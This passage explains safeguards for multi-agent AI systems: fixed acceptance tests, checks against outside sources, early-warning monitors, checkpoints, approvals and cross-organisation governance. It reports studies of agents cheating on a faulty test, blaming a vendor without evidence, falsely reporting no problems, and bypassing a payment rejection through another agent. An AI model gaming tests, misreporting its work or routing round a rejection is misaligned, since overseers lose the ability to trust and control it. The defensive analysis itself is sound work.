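Reid and colleagues call this weakness a task verification gap and recommend checking the system's final output against the user's original task. When agents pay compensation, the check has to come before each payment and add up what every agent has already paid.

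### Tests fixed before the work starts

An acceptance test is a condition the finished work must meet. People can write it before the agents start, when nobody has reinterpreted the goal. For the museum visit, the tests could require a budget that covers sixty pupils at the museum's listed price, a date on which that price applies, and a cost per head below a figure the school set in September. These tests would catch the misread ticket, the Saturday booking and the drifting meaning of "low-cost", provided the price comes from the museum's website and not from the agents' notes.

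The agents must not be able to change the tests, and the tests must be correct. In Vaid's experiments, a single faulty test led many agents to cheat.

Programming is well suited to this approach because software can test much of the result automatically. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. The agents worked in parallel on shared code without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

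According to *Link* (2026), a blog summary of the project, Carlini had to build the tests and feedback that let the agents work without him. The compiler can also compile large existing programs such as the database SQLite. Such programs make a good fixed reference because whether Linux builds, for example, doesn't depend on what the agents agree on.

A successful build can still hide a missing capability. The compiler can't produce the 16-bit x86 code that an ordinary PC needs to start booting Linux, so another tool has to supply it. This was one of several limitations that Carlini couldn't fix.

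*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a second project, which moved Bun, a widely used set of JavaScript tools, to another programming language, largely with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The working original and its test suite gave the new version a standard to meet. At one early point, the new code produced more than 16,000 compiler errors and couldn't even print its version number. Willison (2026) puts the cost of the agents' work at about $165,000. By July 2026, Willison had found signs that the new version was running on millions of devices. Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic, which makes the models they used.

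Even a well-established test suite misses some errors. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined programs that a programming contest site had accepted as correct and found verified logic errors in 2.9% of them. Tests that agents write can be even weaker. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) point out in *All Smoke, No Alarm* that some test files contain no assertions, the statements that compare a result with what it should be. Such a file runs the code without checking the results, so counting test files overstates how much was checked.

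### Returning to sources outside the system

A test is unreliable if the facts it uses are wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend defining key terms in the task instructions and re-checking facts, terms and standards against outside sources from time to time. The agents must not have written these sources themselves, as they had the file that seemed to confirm the AI Village's invented contact list.

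Another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests how much such a check can matter. One agent wrongly blamed an outside vendor for a service failure that an internal change had caused. A second agent could look at the logs and other records before publishing an official explanation. It publicly blamed the vendor in 2 of the 438 runs in which it opened at least one relevant record, and in 37 of the 42 runs in which it opened none.

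The agents chose whether to open a record, so part of this gap may come from differences between careful and careless agents. But the choice also depended on who made the claim. When the claim came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer's staffing and performance rating, 78% of reviewers opened a record and 20.0% blamed the vendor, compared with 98% and 1.7% when it came from an intern. An optional check may therefore be least reliable when an agent is under pressure to accept a claim, which is a good reason to make the check compulsory.

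### Warnings before an error takes hold

A monitor between stages can stop work before later agents build on a mistake. It can apply fixed rules, such as a permitted range for a price, or use another model to judge whether an output looks plausible, though that model may miss the same errors as the agents.

Pitre and colleagues tried to predict errors in debates one round before the errors began. Their early-warning models use data on how the agents' answers are split, which agents have changed their answers, whether anyone has switched back, and how confident the agents say they are, but not the text of the messages. Each model combines the votes of 300 decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests on these data.

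The data came from 304 debates, half of which had ended with a wrong answer. Another model labelled when each error began without knowing the outcome. In the results below, precision is the share of warnings that were right, and recall is the share of errors that the model warned about in time:

| Error | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy without any warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
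| Failure to resolve a disagreement | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Failure to recover after an agent answers "unknown" | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Premature consensus occurred in 134 of the debates. The model would have detected about 92 of these and raised about 62 false alarms in the other 170. A much simpler rule, which warns whenever the agents disagree, had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of only 0.45.

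Precision would be lower if the error were rarer. Suppose premature consensus occurred in 100 of 1,000 debates, and the model's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same. The model would catch 69 cases and raise about 325 false alarms, so about one warning in six would be right.

Pitre and colleagues didn't measure how much time or work false alarms waste. A false alarm that only makes the system fetch a document wastes some time and computation. If every warning called a person, about half of the debates in this sample would have needed one. Even a correct warning of premature consensus doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, because premature consensus was almost as common in debates that ended correctly as in those that didn't. The warnings are therefore better suited to triggering a quick check than to stopping the work.

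The labels are also uncertain. Pitre and colleagues had the debates labelled twice for premature consensus, and the two sets of labels agreed on 81.2% of the debates.

### Saved states to return to

Once a monitor or test has found an error, the system needs a way to remove it. Reid and colleagues recommend checkpoints, so that a long task can return to its last good state. The system has less work to repeat if it finds the error early.

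Restoring one agent's context isn't enough if the error has spread. In the museum example, the system would also have to restore the budget, the shared notes and the other agents' memories to a point before the £6 ticket appeared. Otherwise an agent could read the wrong price in a file and use it again. Agents that have started other agents also have to pass on the order to stop, or the agents they started may continue from the old state.

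Choosing which checkpoint to restore is harder after gradual drift. The latest saved version of the school's notes would already contain most of the change in what "low-cost" means, so the school would have to compare several versions with its original request.

Some actions can't be undone. The system can restore its budget, but the parents will still have read a letter asking for £6.

### Approval before an irreversible step

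Reid and colleagues recommend requiring a person's approval for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, such as a large purchase. Low-risk actions that the system can reverse may need only automatic rules.

An approval can become outdated before an agent acts on it. In one example, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, but lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again immediately before the purchase would have prevented this.

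An approver also needs to see what the decision is based on. In Ma and colleagues' contract experiment, only one of three possible reviewers could see the company policies needed to find a serious fault. The system gave the contract to one of the other two in 149 of 240 runs. The agent that approved contracts then received a summary, which identified the reviewer in only 9 runs.

An approver's answer also doesn't help if other agents don't use it. In one version of the discount workflow, any mention of a large discount triggered a compulsory query to the approver. The approver was involved in 29 of 30 runs, but the customer still received a false email in 7, compared with 9 in the standard version. The approver's reply often didn't change documents that agents had already written. Approval therefore has to control the action itself, so that the email can't be sent without it. The approver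 in these experiments was an agent, but a person would face the same problems.

### When there are too many requests to read

Agents can produce approval requests faster than people can judge them. If a system sends 600 requests a day and each needs three minutes, careful review would take 30 hours. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers may start to trust the system too much, or approve requests without checking them because they are tired. This can happen long before a serious error gets through.

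One recommendation is to set a maximum number of requests per reviewer and to slow or pause the agents when a reviewer reaches it. To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, an organisation can insert requests with known faults and count how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers also need the power to pause the work or withdraw an agent's access to tools, because refusing one request doesn't help much if the agents continue by another route.

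Reid and colleagues don't report how much each of these recommendations reduces errors. The recommendations still show that adding approval points can make oversight worse if the same few people have to handle them.

### Diagnosing a failure and repairing the workflow

Stopping one bad action leaves the workflow that produced it unchanged. Ma and colleagues tested a procedure for finding and fixing the cause:

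1. An auditing agent reads the messages, actions and company rules from a run. It identifies where a requirement first failed, quotes the evidence and proposes what to change. A program checks that every quotation appears in the record.
2. A repair agent changes the workflow. It can't replace the models, remove agents, rewrite the task or change how the experiment measures success.
3. A reviewing agent compares the old and new versions, and returns the repair if it is incomplete, causes a new problem or is needlessly complicated.
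4. The system runs the repaired workflow on new cases, and the auditing agent examines the results.

The auditor first read 100 runs, 44 of which contained a known failure of the kind under study. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a problem in all 44. The program could trace the evidence for 80 of its 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model was only briefly asked for a free-text report. DeepSeek V4 Pro also flagged all 44 runs, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged only 18. Grok often reported no problems in a run before its tools had returned the record it was supposed to inspect.

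Ma and colleagues then repaired one example of each of five failures and tested every repair in 20 new runs:

| Failure | Repair | Runs that still failed | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments exceed the shared cap | Add up all payments before each new one | 0 | No completion figure |
| Official report blames the vendor without evidence | Check the claim against the records before publication | 0 | All 20 reports completed |
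| Email misstates the status of a discount | Check for unfinished approvals before sending | 3 | All 20 emails sent |
| Agent reveals restricted information | Pass on which information the requester may see | 0 | All 20 requests answered |
| Contract signed without a proper review | Require evidence of a legal review of that contract | 0 | All 20 contracts passed on for further review |

The known failures therefore occurred in 3 of 100 runs. This is a good result, but 20 runs are too few to rule out occasional failures, because even with none in 20, the true rate could be as high as about 16%. All the repaired workflows ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results don't show how well the repairs work with weaker models.

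The evidence that the systems still did useful work is less complete than the evidence that they were safe. Every contract in the last test was faulty, so a system that never signed anything would also have passed. The restricted-information test counted any answer that contained a relevant keyword as a response to the request. For the cap, Ma and colleagues confirmed that every total stayed within $40 but did not report how often customers still received compensation they deserved.

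An earlier version of the vendor repair shows why such figures matter. It blocked some reports that had good evidence, and the check had to be revised before all 20 reports could be completed.

New audits of the 100 repaired runs found 30 problems beyond the five target failures. On closer examination, Ma and colleagues classified 14 as related risks, 14 as operational faults and 2 as unconfirmed. After the cap repair, for example, a finance agent sometimes rejected a payment and another service agent then issued it under its own authority. The total stayed below $40, so the new check passed, but the agents had bypassed the rejection. A repaired workflow needs tests for its other requirements as well as for the original failure.

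### Tasks with no clear test

Reid and colleagues describe software as an exception, because programs can check much of the work and errors show up quickly. A legal argument usually needs a qualified person to judge it. A long-term plan may have no known best answer to compare it with, and its mistakes may not appear for months.

Tests can still cover parts of such tasks. A program can check whether a legal document cites real cases and meets a deadline, even if it can't check whether the argument is persuasive. People can also write down in advance what would make them reject a plan, such as exceeding a budget. But agents may concentrate on the parts with tests and neglect the rest. A person still has to judge whether the whole result serves its purpose.

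Testing a multi-agent system before using it is harder than testing one agent, because the number of possible interactions grows quickly as agents are added and the same starting point can lead to different results. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and gradually making the conditions more realistic. Testers can delay a message or damage an intermediate result to see whether the system recovers.

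### Who can apply which control

All these safeguards require someone with the power to use them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the rules that interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a common set of rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared framework for what passes between them |
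| Open environments | No central authority governs them | Each organisation for its own agents, with anything wider depending on voluntary standards and public infrastructure |

The shared cap is easiest to enforce in the first tier. A company that owns all five service agents can make them use one payment ledger. It can also test them together, restore their files and stop them all at once.

Suppose an airline, a hotel and a booking platform each have an agent that compensates the same traveller for a cancelled trip. None of them can see the total unless they agree to share their payment records. They also need a common definition of compensation, since one might count a voucher at full value and another not at all. In this second tier, a joint agreement can define such terms, require tests of the whole system and settle disputes. Shared software can enforce message formats and keep a record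 that no participant can secretly alter.

Rollback also becomes harder. A company can restore its own files, but it can't recall data that another company has received or goods that a supplier has shipped. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a waiting period before important transactions become final, so that people have time to cancel them.

In the third tier, the company may be dealing with an agent whose owner it can't identify. It can't inspect that agent, make it take part in a test or order it to stop. The company can still limit what its own agent may spend or disclose, and require approval before its own agent makes a commitment.

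A company can enter a higher tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a customer service system built for people may end up dealing with customers' own agents. In the shared-cap experiment, the customer was a model instructed to seek compensation from one agent after another and conceal what it had already received. A company could add up its own payments to such a customer, but it could not control how many other companies the same agent was asking.
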